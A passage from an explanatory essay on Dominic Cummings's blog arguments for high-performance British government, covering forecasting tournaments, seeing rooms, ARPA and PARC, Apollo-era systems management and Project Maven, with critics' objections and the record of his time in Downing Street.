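# Dominic Cummings's blog on high-performance government, ARPA and seeing rooms

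## The blog and its argument about why governments fail

Dominic Cummings is a British political strategist who was chief adviser to the prime minister, Boris Johnson, from July 2019 to November 2020. In the years before his appointment, he argued on his blog that governments could perform far better if they copied a few unusually productive organisations, such as NASA during the Apollo programme and the American laboratories where researchers developed the personal computer. He called this goal "high performance government", meaning government that sets clear goals, learns from error and delivers as well as the best teams elsewhere.

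At 30 Cummings was director of strategy to Iain Duncan Smith, then leader of the Conservative Party, and he later spent three years in the Department for Education as chief adviser to Michael Gove, according to the New Statesman (2020). From 2015 to 2016 he directed Vote Leave, which campaigned for Britain to leave the European Union. When Johnson asked him to come to Downing Street, he set conditions. He later told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that two of them were a doubled science budget and "some ARPA-like entity", a research funder modelled on an American defence agency of the 1960s. He then had nearly sixteen months to try out his ideas.

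### The posts

The blog is long and untidy. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2020) wrote that Cummings could not express himself "systematically or concisely", but acknowledged that he had consistently favoured using data science to improve government. A few pieces contain most of the argument.

The first, *Some thoughts on education and political priorities*, is an essay of about 240 pages that he published in 2013 on leaving the Department for Education. It proposes an "Odyssean" education, a term he took from the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, which would combine mathematics and science with the humanities and practice in running complex projects. He already listed "a UK DARPA" among the new institutions he wanted for Britain. A University of Bath academic who reviewed the essay at the time later republished the review, judging on rereading that it had been too generous to Cummings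 but still helped to explain his worldview. Cummings published *The Hollow Men II*, an insider's account of Whitehall, in 2014.

Early in 2017 Cummings began a series on "the unrecognised simplicities of effective action". Its second part covers the management of the Apollo programme and the American missile projects before it. The blog post *Management by the Unusually Competent* (2017) carried extracts from that part on 16 February 2017. *Real expertise versus bogus expertise* (2026) reprints long passages from a later post, which contrasts the two kinds of expertise. Cummings finished that post no earlier than January 2018, since it mentions the collapse that month of Carillion, a British construction and outsourcing company. Another 2018 essay is titled *On the ARPA/PARC 'Dream Machine', science funding, high performance, and UK national strategy*.

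Three posts date from 2019. *On the referendum #31* deals with government procurement and with Project Maven, a crash Pentagon programme to apply artificial intelligence to drone video. Cummings argues that management and operational ideas, which are very hard to change fast, limit what governments do with a new technology far more than the technology itself does. Post #32, of 11 March, is about science funding and productivity. In post #33, written before he entered Downing Street that July, he draws on work on tools for thought by the physicist Michael Nielsen and the designer Bret Victor, and argues for "seeing rooms", whose displays and interactive models would help a group understand a complex situation and decide what to do.

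Readers need archived copies of these posts, because another 2019 post, on pandemics, was edited after publication. Full Fact (2020), in *A 2019 Dominic Cummings blog post was recently edited to explicitly mention a coronavirus*, confirmed from the Internet Archive that a paragraph about SARS, a coronavirus, was added on or about 14 April 2020. About six weeks later, Cummings told reporters that he had written about the coronavirus threat the year before.

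### The diagnosis

Cummings starts by asking when experience makes people good at something. In the passages that *Real expertise versus bogus expertise* reprints, he gives two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to allow good predictions, and it must give people enough good feedback to find and correct their errors. Physics and fighting meet both conditions. A physicist's wrong prediction fails in the laboratory, and a fighter who misreads an opponent finds out at once. Macroeconomic forecasting, political punditry and active fund management meet neither condition well, so people in those fields can have long careers and become very confident without getting better at what they claim to know. Here he draws on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research into the accuracy of political forecasts.

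Cummings then moves from individuals to institutions. He argues that scientists and traders are no less prone to error than ministers, but they work within systems that catch their errors. Scientists publish their methods, and others repeat their experiments. Firms in a market try different things, and those that fail lose money. Neither system depends on a wise person at the top. In his Apollo essay, *The unrecognised simplicities of effective action #2*, Cummings describes "a system failure" in politics, which lacks the error-correcting features of markets and science, "so it cannot fix itself".

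He writes that he instead found a system that rewards seniority, process and prestige. The details are the most persuasive part of the case because they explain how bad news gets lost. Departments give the Treasury false numbers, and the Treasury lacks the expertise to check most of them. Managers prefer good news, and by the time a long-term project goes wrong, the officials responsible have moved to better-paid posts. Officials at the education department and the Foreign Office destroyed their own libraries, which made it harder to learn whether an earlier government had tried the same policy.

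Ministers take the blame in public but can do little to change any of this. They cannot hire officials, fire them or set their incentives, and they rarely stay in a post long enough to learn much about it. Permanent secretaries, the officials who run British departments, are civil servants by design. *The World According to Dominic Cummings*, a reader's digest of the blog, explains that the prime minister makes the final choice among candidates for these posts, but the civil service draws up the list. Cummings complains that control over the criteria gives the civil service control over the outcome.

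Slowness makes the damage worse. Cummings borrows the idea of a loop in which a combatant observes, orients, decides and acts from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel. The combatant who completes the loop faster forces the opponent to react to a situation that has already changed. Cummings writes that political organisations are "both too sluggish and too impetuous", meaning that they take too long over decisions that ought to be fast and rush the ones that deserve time.

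These failures might be curable, but governments resist the cure, which Cummings calls the "meta-problem". Faster feedback would expose the mistakes of people who rose under the old rules, and open recruitment would bring in their rivals. He recalls an education department official telling Gove's team that they were "a mutant virus" and that the official was the immune system. *On the referendum #31* offers a military parallel. After the First World War everyone could see that tanks were possible, yet for two decades the British and French bureaucracies kept the best ideas for using them out of official planning. German officers got further, partly because they had to rebuild their destroyed forces from scratch after 1918. Cummings admits that this is a crude summary of a complicated history, but he draws the practical rule that innovation is more likely when a new organisation gets the job.

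By the same reasoning, Cummings expects little from changing ministers or policies alone. A competent minister who replaces an incompetent one gets the same filtered information, is equally unable to hire or fire, and leaves after a similarly short time. A better policy still has to pass through the same department. Cummings says this is why officials and ministers learn so little from scandals such as Carillion's collapse or the purchase of Britain's aircraft carriers. The headlines pass, and "officials and ministers keep failing in the same ways". Between 1906 and 1914, he writes, the British prime minister, the foreign secretary and the senior military leaders held only one proper meeting about how foreign and military policy fitted together, on 23 August 1911. He finds similar failures in 1870 and the late 1930s. If different people keep making the same mistake, the fault probably lies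 in what they have in common. He therefore wants reformers to change the general conditions (who gets in, what earns promotion, how fast errors surface) and expects solutions to particular problems to "pop out" afterwards.

He also thinks the change would be cheap. In the opening post of the 2017 series, he estimated that less than a million dollars could significantly improve the decisions of the hundred most powerful people in Britain or the world, and that a decade-long project costing around £10 million could have dramatic effects. He supports this by comparing government with the stock market. Investors who spot a mispriced share get rich by buying it, which corrects the price, so easy opportunities vanish. Nobody in government earns a comparable reward for copying Apollo, so its lesson has gone unused for fifty years. He gives no calculation for either figure where it appears, so both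 are best read as statements of confidence.

The evidence about Whitehall is mostly one adviser's testimony about one department, and Cummings is fairly candid about its limits. He writes in *The Hollow Men II* that there are many great officials, that younger ones saved him from his own mistakes, and that the chaos of his first months in early 2011 no longer described the department by 2014. That last concession is awkward for him because he says the department had improved in many ways and mentions that all but one of its senior people had changed. Replacing people seems to have done some good. He could answer that Gove's team also changed how the department ran its projects, which is likely, but then a determined minister had achieved a good deal without first rebuilding the system.

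In the digest of his blog, Cummings says that officials have the advantage over ministers because they outlast them, but also that officials change jobs too often to be held to account. These complaints are compatible if the advantage lies in job security and the power to obstruct, since an official can be both hard to dismiss and new to the subject. A reader commenting on *The World According to Dominic Cummings* raised an objection that is harder to answer, which is that ministers with the power to appoint experts may choose bad ones, or may each sack the last minister's experts so that no project ever finishes. Cummings shows that the present rules select for the wrong things, but he gives less reason to think that new rules would keep selecting for the right ones once people learned to game them.

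Critics with policy experience dispute Cummings's explanation of why governments fail. In *What Dominic Cummings Gets Wrong*, the policy writer Sam Freedman (2022) reads Cummings as believing that institutions are full of idiots who benefit from blocking change, and as wanting to find geniuses and remove every restriction on them. This reading is harsher than the text, since Cummings warns in the Apollo essay that high-performance teams are "inherently dangerous" and that in many areas people should be wary of giving them centralised power. Freedman objects more convincingly that Cummings takes his examples mostly from the American military or from single-party states, where leaders face less opposition than a minister does.

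Giles Wilkes, quoted in *Dominic Cummings Should Read the Research* (2020), says that few people leave government baffled for want of an answer and that most are "worn down by the sheer political impossibility of doing it". A commenter on the blog digest tells a story, heard from a friend at London's city hall, that shows how the two views overlap. A computer model identified an obviously useful bus route, but residents of expensive streets objected and the plan was dropped. Officials then discovered that the same objections had stopped much the same route two or three times before. A departmental historian, such as Cummings wants, would have warned the officials but would not have prevented the objections.

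His own theory also implies a limit to what better management can do. It can improve feedback, the second of his conditions for expertise, but it can do little about the first, a regular environment. A rocket engine behaves much the same from one day to the next, whereas each welfare reform is introduced in a different economy and affects a different public.

### ARPA's computing office and PARC

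Cummings wrote in post #32 that "ARPA-PARC created the internet and personal computing", a passage that Terence Kealey quotes and attacks in *No to ARPA*. The US Defense Department founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in 1958 and renamed it DARPA in 1972. J. C. R. Licklider arrived in October 1962 to run its computing programme. According to a magazine profile that Deneen (2001) passed on to a mailing list in *Computing's Johnny Appleseed*, Licklider had led the human-factors team on SAGE, an air-defence system in which computers combined radar data for human operators, and saw it as a model of partnership between people and machines.

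Licklider was the first director of what became known as the Information Processing Techniques Office. Kita (2003) writes in *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO* that the office had the largest budget for computer research of any federal agency. Licklider divided the money among only a handful of organisations. Eight of the first nine it funded, in 1963, had projects related to time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once. The office's funding brought time-sharing into the mainstream. Its budget was still small by ARPA's standards. Kernohan points out in *Dominic Cummings on ARIA and research funding* that computing was a sideline at the agency in the 1960s.

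Robert Taylor, who later ran the same office, had the idea of a general system for reaching distant computers, which led to the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. According to *Where Wizards Stay Up Late*, computers were scarce and expensive, and ARPA wanted more people to use the ones it was paying for. This explanation is better supported than the popular story that the ARPANET's designers wanted a network that could survive nuclear attack.

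Xerox, the photocopier company, founded its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1970. Kealey describes how researchers whom ARPA had supported followed Taylor there after the Mansfield amendment, passed by Congress in 1969, restricted the Defense Department to research with a direct military purpose. At PARC they developed much of what people now recognise as a personal computer, including windows, icons and the graphical desktop. Apple and Microsoft later built businesses on those ideas. Alan Kay, one of the researchers, had no doubt that PARC would have failed without Taylor. In *Some excerpts from recent Alan Kay emails* (2017), he credits the funders of that period with understanding that they had become funders by getting control of money, while the people they ought to fund had spent those years getting better at their art.

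Cummings's phrase simplifies this a good deal. The Air Force, the Army, the Navy, NASA and the National Science Foundation also paid for research that led to desktop computing, and PARC belonged to a private company. Still, the sequence from Licklider's grants to Taylor's laboratory is real, and at several points in it a small number of people had unusual freedom to decide how money was spent.

Cummings's three main proposals each rest on a claim that his critics reject. The first is that people in power would make better decisions if they had better information from forecasting, models and seeing rooms. The second is that the methods that worked for Apollo would work in ordinary government. The third is that a state can get more from its research money by giving it to a few able people, with few controls on how they spend it, than by using the usual system of grants and committees.

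## Would forecasting, better tools and seeing rooms improve decisions?

In post #33, published in June 2019, Cummings complained about the primitive technology that ministers and officials use to make decisions and forecasts. He took his ideas for replacing it from Nielsen and Victor.

Nielsen writes about cognitive technologies, or tools for thought, which are media and software that let people think in ways they otherwise could not. Arabic numerals are an old example, since anyone who has learned them can do a long multiplication on paper that would be tedious in Roman numerals. One of the newer tools that interested Cummings lets people choose which facts to remember, something they normally leave to chance. The user writes down a fact as a question, and the program shows it again at growing intervals, perhaps after a day, then a week, then a month. The intervals are meant to bring each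 question back shortly before the user forgets the answer. Cummings added that people who work on education policy give almost no thought to how to improve learning.

In their talk *Seeing Spaces*, Victor, a former Apple designer, and Hellman (2014) proposed filling "maker spaces", shared workshops where people build things, with displays that help the builders understand what they have made. Suppose a small robot keeps driving into a wall. Its builder can see that it fails but not why. To see inside the robot, the builder needs a display of what its sensors detect and what its program does with the signals. To see across time, the builder needs a recording of every run to go back to the moment when things went wrong. To see across possibilities, the builder needs to try many settings and compare the results side by side.

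### From the workshop to the Cabinet room

In post #33, Cummings applies these ideas to government. He compares the kind of room in which leaders met in the summer of 1914 and during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 with modern control rooms, such as NASA's Mission Control and the centres that run power grids and the Large Hadron Collider. Discussing the post in *The Dreamings of Dominic Cummings*, in the London Review of Books, James Meek describes the contrast between banks of shared screens and the Downing Street table with its green baize. Cummings wrote that Lord Salisbury, prime minister in the late nineteenth century, at least used the fireplace as a tool, burning sensitive papers in it after meetings. The fireplace had since been blocked, and the clock did not work when Cummings was last there.

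Cummings expects better tools and better decisions to reinforce each other. If people can examine a model during a meeting, they can argue from evidence, find a mistake while it is still easy to correct, and improve the model for the next meeting.

The comparison with control rooms is less persuasive for 1914 than it looks. Engineers designed the power grid, put sensors where they wanted them and know roughly how it responds. The British cabinet needed to know what the German and Austro-Hungarian governments intended, which sensors can't measure. A good model might still have helped ministers see how one country's mobilisation left the others less time to act.

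Cummings also wanted dynamic documents, which contain a working model so that readers can change its assumptions and see the result. In an invented example, a minister receives a report on a new disease with 100 known cases. One case in twenty needs a hospital bed, 1,000 beds are free and, for simplicity, no patient leaves hospital. After *t* days there are 100 × 2^(*t*/*d*) cases, where *d* is the number of days that cases take to double. The minister can change *d* with a slider.

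| Doubling time | Growth over 30 days | Cases on day 30 | Beds needed on day 30 | Beds run out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 64-fold | 6,400 | 320 | about day 38 |
| 3 days | 1,024-fold | 102,400 | 5,120 | about day 23 |

A printed report that assumed cases double every five days would show the minister a hospital system two-thirds empty after a month. If the minister moves the slider to three days, the beds run out within the month, about a fortnight sooner than before. If the minister then doubles the starting figure from 100 cases to 200, the beds run out only one doubling time sooner, which is three or five days. The document can't supply the true doubling time, but it shows that this value matters most. The minister therefore learns to ask first how sure the scientists are about it and how it could be measured better.

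In March 2020 Cummings wanted to publish the code of the government's epidemic models so that people could "play with it themselves", according to the House of Commons' *Oral evidence* (2021), the transcript of his appearance before two committees. Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, agreed, but Cummings said it was too late by then.

### Forecasting tournaments

Many of the numbers a government needs for its models are people's judgements about the future. Cummings wanted to find out whose judgement to trust. In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for specific events, such as whether a named leader will leave office by a certain date, and the organisers score them against what happens.

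The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better. If the event happens, a forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 and a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25. If it does not happen, the bolder forecast scores 0.64 and the cautious one still scores 0.25. The organisers average the scores over many questions, so one lucky guess has little effect on the result.

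Under this rule, forecasters also get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Exaggerating worsens the score, a penalty that pundits don't face. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. A forecast of 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 0.9 worsens it to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same score the forecaster would get by saying 0.5 every time.

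Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* recounts how Philip Tetlock studied forecasting for two decades before the American government took an interest. He collected more than 28,000 predictions from almost 300 experts and found most of them only slightly better than chance. The experts with the biggest media presence did worst. After the failure to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, the United States set up IARPA, a research agency for its intelligence services. IARPA sponsored a forecasting programme from 2010 to 2015. In a tournament that began in 2011, research teams competed to find the best way of forecasting the kind of event that intelligence analysts worry about.

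Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, put its most accurate forecasters, whom he called superforecasters, into groups and combined their answers. An algorithm gave more weight to people with better records, then moved the combined forecast away from 50%, so that an average of 80% became 95% and 30% became 15%. The team made this adjustment because each person has only part of the relevant information and is rightly cautious, while the group as a whole knows more than any member. The team won, and was at least a third more accurate than the other research teams.

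This is the best evidence behind any of Cummings's proposals on decisions, because the organisers fixed the questions in advance and scored the answers. But it is narrow. Tetlock found that accuracy fell towards chance for events about five years away, and many government decisions have effects over longer periods. A tournament can test forecasts of whether unemployment will pass a given level by December, but not whether a minister should accept higher unemployment in return for lower inflation. The contest also did not measure whether better forecasts led anyone to make better decisions.

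Cummings's own account of the pandemic supports the idea but also shows its limits. He told the House of Commons committees that Tetlock had warned against words such as "reasonable" and "likely" because they confuse everybody, and that the official phrase "reasonable worst-case scenario" had caused such confusion. At the end of February 2020 people took it to mean something that would not happen, but by 13 March it was the central planning assumption. He also said that he was told on about 2 March that the scenario had a 20% chance. That is the kind of number Tetlock recommends, yet Cummings did not press the prime minister to change course until the night of 11 March.

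### Tetlock's reply

On 2 January 2020 Cummings posted a job advertisement on his blog. Solomons notes in *Inside the Cummings Revolution* that it asked for unusual economists, unusual data scientists and "super-talented weirdos" to work in Downing Street. One recruit was Andrew Sabisky, who called himself a superforecaster. Journalists soon found his earlier remarks on eugenics and on giving psychoactive drugs to all schoolchildren, and he left within days. When asked whether he regretted the appointment, Cummings told reporters to read Tetlock "instead of political pundits who don't know what they're talking about".

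Dunn (2020), in *Better explanations translate into better predictions*, put this to Tetlock, who gave a more careful account of his own research. He told the New Statesman that pundits also tell stories, frame issues and draw lessons from history, and that his data showed marked differences between individual experts as well as an unimpressive average. Dunn connects this research with Michael Gove's remark during the 2016 referendum that Britain had had enough of experts. Tetlock had already objected to that reading in the 2017 edition of his earlier book, where he wrote that "know-nothings" had seized on the book as proof that knowledge is useless.

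He did not reject Cummings's interest in the method, however. He said tournaments let politicians check the records of the people who advise them, and that a Labour government could use them just as well. His only worry was that the public would come to associate forecasting with one political side. The Sabisky affair was a poor advertisement for forecasting. A good Brier score shows that someone forecasts events well, but it isn't evidence about their judgement on eugenics, and tournaments exist so that people don't have to rely on forecasters' own claims about their skill.

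### The case against

Some critics accept that better information is useful but deny that governments fail for lack of it. *Dominic Cummings Should Read the Research* instead blames poor consultation before laws are drafted, weak scrutiny by Parliament and a cabinet system that encourages groupthink. It also doubts that a control centre could have stopped ministers panicking over Covid-19 or the 2020 A-level results. Cummings had partly conceded the point in post #31, where he wrote that management holds governments back more than technology does.

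Meek, by contrast, objects that the engineers and military planners whom Cummings admires work on things that have solutions, whereas health and education are "great soupy swirls of problems and solutions". People in a control room will therefore favour whatever its screens can show. Officials can display a minute-by-minute count of patients who wait more than four hours more easily than they can show whether a doctor listened. A minister who watches that count all day will press hospitals to reduce it, and some will do so at the expense of listening to patients. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *What now for Downing Street's data revolution?* (2020) quotes a critic who warned of officials treating data as the answer to any problem "rather than starting with the problem first".

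There are few good historical tests of whether seeing rooms improve decisions. Klöckner and Thoring (2024), in *The evolution of design patterns in joint decision-making spaces*, trace such rooms from the map tables of the Second World War to virtual reality, and report that little is known about how a room's design affects the decisions people make in it. The most famous civilian example, the operations room of Chile's Project Cybersyn in 1972, was meant to help officials discuss a complex system with the options displayed around them, but Klöckner and Thoring say it never got beyond a mock-up. A bigger screen can make a discussion less open. They note that when planners moved from shared tables to wall screens, the rooms came to face one way, which may have helped lead to the PowerPoint meeting.

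### Downing Street in 2020

Cummings brought the physicist Ben Warner into Number 10 after the December 2019 election to build a data and analysis office. According to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *How Dominic Cummings wasted the greatest opportunity of his life* (2020), Warner wanted to link household records across government, covering income, benefits, education, health and crime, much as New Zealand had done. Cummings hoped that a new unit would monitor departments in real time and show the prime minister which were underperforming. In January 2020 he also tried to move the whole Number 10 staff into a better office layout, but he lost the argument.

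The pandemic arrived before much of this existed. According to openDemocracy, a witness told the Covid inquiry that data reached Downing Street through emails, spreadsheets and people "reading off scraps of paper onto whiteboards". At one point Public Health England compiled its list of patients from individual emails. The government's retrospective, *Chapter 4: situational awareness, analysis and assessment*, describes data sets that officials could not share or link, and others that they had to create from scratch. Cummings was right in his basic complaint that the British state could not see what was happening to it.

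The days that followed are the closest thing to a test of his theory, although most of the detail comes from him. On 7 March a data scientist told him that the official plan could be "mad". On the evening of 13 March, after seeing graphs in which even the best case overwhelmed the health service several times over, he and Warner sketched an alternative on a whiteboard. They showed the graphs to Boris Johnson the next morning. An ordinary whiteboard, some charts and a few people able to read them were enough to change the advice. Cummings said that he could not follow much of the modelling himself and relied on Warner and on outsiders such as the mathematician Tim Gowers. This suggests that he was right to want more scientists in the building, and that a seeing room's equipment matters less.

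Bad data did the most damage. Because of a lack of testing, the models put the peak in June. Official graphs still showed a June peak a week after the lockdown of 23 March, although deaths and intensive-care numbers had already made it clear that this must be wrong. Better screens would still have displayed the wrong peak. After Johnson had seen the right graphs, Cummings told him that there was no lockdown plan. There was no plan for shielding vulnerable people either, so officials put one together in two all-night sessions.

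The later record is similar. Over the summer, the contact-tracing service failed to reach a fifth of the people who tested positive, the Bureau reports, and in October it temporarily lost more than 10,000 cases because it relied on Excel spreadsheets, a weakness that Number 10 had known about for months. People whose work is shown on a dashboard also know that it gives power to those who can see it. When Johnson asked for a live dashboard of the health service's performance, Simon Stevens, who ran the service, reportedly resisted and asked what use the prime minister would have for such detail. Number 10 got a simplified version.

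Cummings got a control room in September 2020. *Warnings from a whitewashed room as Dominic Cummings launches new mission* (Elliott, Swinford and Kempsell, 2020) describes rows of desks and television screens in Room 38 at 70 Whitehall, where Cummings sat with Warner, the policy unit and the team that tracked whether departments were carrying out the government's plans. The screens were supposed to show progress on the main priorities, but on the opening day they showed a PowerPoint presentation. Some who worked there thought the room was more like *The Office* than NASA. Johnson preferred to stay in Number 10, and neither the chancellor's team nor the Brexit negotiators moved in.

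Cummings left government on 13 November, about ten weeks later. Room 38 was too short-lived and too far from his design to be a fair trial of seeing rooms. Elliott and colleagues describe no interactive models in it. Even as the prime minister's most powerful adviser, Cummings struggled to get Johnson into the room. Cummings has a better claim to success with the data team. A government statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) lists a data and science team in Number 10 from the summer of 2020, and he helped to create it by hiring Warner for that purpose.

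### What came afterwards

Britain's nearest equivalent to a seeing room, the National Situation Centre, opened ten months after Cummings left Downing Street. It sits beside the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms (COBR), where ministers meet in emergencies. Its analysts combine data on weather, traffic, hospitals and power supplies to work out what a crisis will affect next. During the fuel shortages of 2021, according to BBC News' *Inside the government's secret data room*, the centre identified the areas running short, and the government sent tankers with military drivers there. Deciding where to send the tankers depended on information, and the government also had the drivers to act on it.

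The centre has grown since. In September 2025 Jarvis (2025), the minister responsible, told Parliament in *National Situation Centre* that the centre had mapped or taken in more than 700 data sets and could quickly produce analysis for almost 90% of the risks on the national register. Users can also combine several risks to see which effects get worse when they happen together, which is fairly close to Victor's idea of seeing across possibilities. Journalists who visited that July for BBC News' *What happens inside the government's crisis room* saw maps of people who might need help first, such as customers who depend on electricity for medical reasons. Jarvis (2026) has since announced that the Cabinet Office merged its COBR and resilience teams under one director. Jarvis also calls the centre an international benchmark, but the number of data sets doesn't show whether it helps ministers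 do anything better.

It is unclear how much of this is due to Cummings. He told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he had worked on the Integrated Review, the government's review of defence and security policy, so he may have had some influence on crisis planning. But neither BBC report mentions him, and the 2025 one presents the centre as a response to the failures of the pandemic, which would have given any government enough reason to build one.

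Much the same is true of Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting tournament for British officials that began in 2020. Arc Digital traces it to the American contests and does not mention Cummings. Officials log on anonymously, answer 30 to 40 live questions using only public information, and are ranked by accuracy. By about the first year of Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine, they had made more than 10,000 forecasts. Some 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries had taken part, though only about 200 did so regularly. Those figures are too old to show how much officials use it now, and the results are secret. By that stage of the war, no US intelligence agency was running a tournament. Tetlock suggests this was because the scores had embarrassed experienced analysts, which is the kind of resistance Cummings would predict.

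Some of the missing evidence would be easy to get. The organisers of Cosmic Bazaar could publish average Brier scores on expired questions, alongside the probabilities in official assessments written at the same time. Klöckner and Thoring propose recreating different room layouts in virtual reality and comparing how groups use them. The Cabinet Office could randomly assign teams in its emergency exercises, half to a dynamic document and half to a printed briefing, and have judges grade the decisions without knowing which format each team used.

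After every crisis, reviewers could record when a usable warning arrived, when ministers decided, and when the decision had a practical effect. This would help show whether poor information or slow delivery causes more delay. By Cummings's dates for March 2020, seven days passed between the warning and the meeting with Johnson, and nine more before lockdown, some of them lost to missing plans and some to Johnson's second thoughts. Those dates leave out the weeks when a lack of tests hid the epidemic, so better information might have saved more time than anything else in that case. If most of the delay in other crises came after ministers had decided, extra money would do more good in the departments that carry out the decisions.

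## Can government copy Apollo's management and buy faster?

Cummings's ideas about management deal with this later stage, when ministers have decided and somebody has to carry out the decision. He took them from systems management, the methods that American officers and engineers developed for missiles and Apollo to keep the parts of a large project consistent. In his Apollo essay he contrasts them with the "scientific management" of Frederick Winslow Taylor, who produced more steel by breaking skilled work into simple tasks and telling workers not to think. That approach fails on a new kind of rocket, because the engineers know more about the job than their managers.

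### Schriever and the single yearly approval

In August 1954 General Bernard Schriever took charge of the US Air Force's programme to build intercontinental ballistic missiles. A committee under the mathematician John von Neumann had recommended that a new group run the programme, and said this group "must be relieved of excessive detailed regulation", according to the extracts in *Management by the Unusually Competent*. Schriever did not get that freedom at first. According to the historian Stephen Johnson in *The Secret of Apollo*, the Air Force needed 38 approvals or agreements before it could develop missile test facilities. The money came from several budgets, and each needed its own justification.

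Schriever and Trevor Gardner, a senior civilian in the Air Force, won President Eisenhower's support in 1955. They then formed a committee to recommend changes and filled it with people who, as Schriever later put it, "would come up with the right answers". From that November, Schriever submitted one development plan a year, covering money, facilities, testing and staff, and needed one approval for it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF’s Missile Program* (1964), securing funds for new construction under the ordinary procedure took at least eighteen months. Johnson found that managers had cut the lead time for industrial facilities from 251 days to 43 by 1958.

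The new procedure gave one manager both technical and budget authority. The Atlas missile shows why that helps. Engineers advising Schriever found that a blunter nose cone would weigh half as much, which cut the weight of the whole missile from 460,000 pounds to 240,000 and the number of engines from five to three. That one change altered the specification and cost of almost everything else, so one person needed the authority to adjust it all together.

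Schriever also spent money to save time, through what he called concurrency. Engineers normally finish a design, then test it, then mass-produce it, but Schriever overlapped these stages. He also developed a second missile, Titan, in case Atlas failed. Developing two designs costs more, but if each has a 60% chance of working and their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.4² = 84%.

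This freedom did a lot of damage. Engineers and contractors agreed design changes in conversation without recording them in contracts, so costs ran far beyond planned funding. Atlas failed at an alarming rate in tests in 1956 and 1957. The Air Force's historian, Richard Hallion, writes in the foreword to Johnson's *The United States Air Force and the Culture of Innovation* (2002) that the programme also lost some necessary checks when it bypassed red tape.

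The remedy was configuration management. An engineer who wants to change a part that others depend on must first estimate the effect on cost and schedule, then get approval, then make sure that everyone affected knows. In *The unrecognised simplicities of effective action #2*, Cummings quotes one participant as saying that before this "we were having random success", meaning that the team could not repeat what had worked. Suppose that a benefits office changes its definition of a household while the council tax system keeps the old one. Thousands of families then get the wrong bill, even though both offices' computers are working correctly. Configuration management would stop the benefits office from making the change until the council tax office had tested it.

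The missile programme therefore supports a narrower rule than "cut the bureaucracy". Schriever removed outsiders who could say no, but his engineers later had to impose strict rules on themselves. Cummings's checklist of Apollo's lessons, in the edited version titled *Communication as the lifeblood of complex projects* (2017), accepts "lots of process and documentation" as long as people use it to get the work done and not to protect themselves. A minister who copied only the single yearly approval would miss the rules the engineers added after the Atlas failures.

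### Mueller at NASA

George Mueller brought these methods to NASA when he took over human spaceflight in 1963. According to Cummings, he inherited a management council of 14 and cut it to four: himself and the directors of the three main centres. With so few members, each director could commit a whole centre to a decision and couldn't blame anyone else for it afterwards.

Mueller also introduced matrix management, in which people answer both to the head of their own department and to the manager of the project. He set up five offices at headquarters, for programme control, systems engineering, testing, reliability and flight operations, and the same five at every centre. A tester in Texas who found a fault could tell the testing office in Washington the same day, without sending the news up through one hierarchy and down another. Mueller also replaced monthly updates with daily ones and had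 all the data displayed in a central control room, the model for Cummings's seeing rooms.

Meetings began with whatever was going wrong. Schriever had held monthly "Black Saturdays", at which managers reviewed the whole project and made a named person responsible for each problem. He told them he would not fire anyone for bringing bad news but would fire anyone who failed to bring it. This practice is the easiest of the methods for a government department to copy, and it addresses the complaint about Whitehall that Cummings documents best.

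Europe offers some evidence that Apollo's methods can work elsewhere. Johnson compares Apollo with Europa, a rocket whose stages came from different countries under an agency that could neither award contracts nor direct the engineering. When the German and Italian teams first joined their sections, the connecting rings had different diameters. Every attempt to fly the stages together failed. The European Space Agency, which replaced that body, borrowed heavily from NASA's management and succeeded.

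Apollo is weaker support for Cummings's maxim that saving time saves money. Mueller believed it, and complained that yearly budgets forced him to make choices that cost more in the long run. But according to *The Program Management Concept*, a copy of a NASA history, the fixed deadline and the emphasis on safety made Apollo cost much more than a slower programme would have.

### Project Maven

Cummings found a modern example in Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-video programme, which began in April 2017. His account in *On the referendum #31* relies on long quotations from an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. A team of analysts working around the clock could examine only a fraction of what one drone recorded, and much of their work was counting cars and people and typing the totals into a spreadsheet.

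Maven started with six people, none of them an expert in AI. Their first job was to bring outside researchers together with the analysts who would use the software. People labelled more than 150,000 images by hand so that the software could learn what to look for. In an ordinary defence purchase, one organisation writes the requirements, another develops the product and a third puts it into service, and each finishes before the next begins. Maven's team did the labelling, programming and user testing at the same time, so analysts could correct the developers early. Just over six months after work began, the first algorithms were supporting missions against Islamic State.

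Cummings concludes that the Pentagon found its own bureaucracy harder to overcome than the enemy. Maven is good evidence for part of this, since commercial laboratories already had the technology and the Pentagon had been unable to buy it. The evidence that the software worked well is weaker, because Cummings quotes praise from its users but no figures for how often it missed a vehicle or mistook one thing for another.

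The project at least lasted. Google, one of its contractors, decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after employees protested, and faster procurement would not have removed that obstacle. By 2025 the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, was a large programme. NATO bought a version that spring, and in May the Pentagon raised the limit on Palantir's contract to about $1.3 billion. A large organisation had adopted a project started by a team of six, which most pilot projects don't achieve.

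In the same post Cummings worries about what happens if governments apply these lessons only to weapons. American and Russian nuclear forces remain ready to launch on warning, false alarms have nearly caused war, and he expects AI to make such crises faster and more confusing. He also considers a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. He estimates that a state might spend at least 5% to 8% of GDP on AGI if it saw the race as a matter of survival. Open systems are usually more secure because outsiders find their flaws, but that takes trial and error. Cummings contrasts this with AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that people building something smarter than themselves "have to get it right on the first try". He calls for a new global institution but doesn't design one. A reader of the Apollo essay had made a simpler point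 about President Trump's proposed border wall, which was that excellent project management is only as valuable as the projects it is used for.

### Would the methods work outside rocketry?

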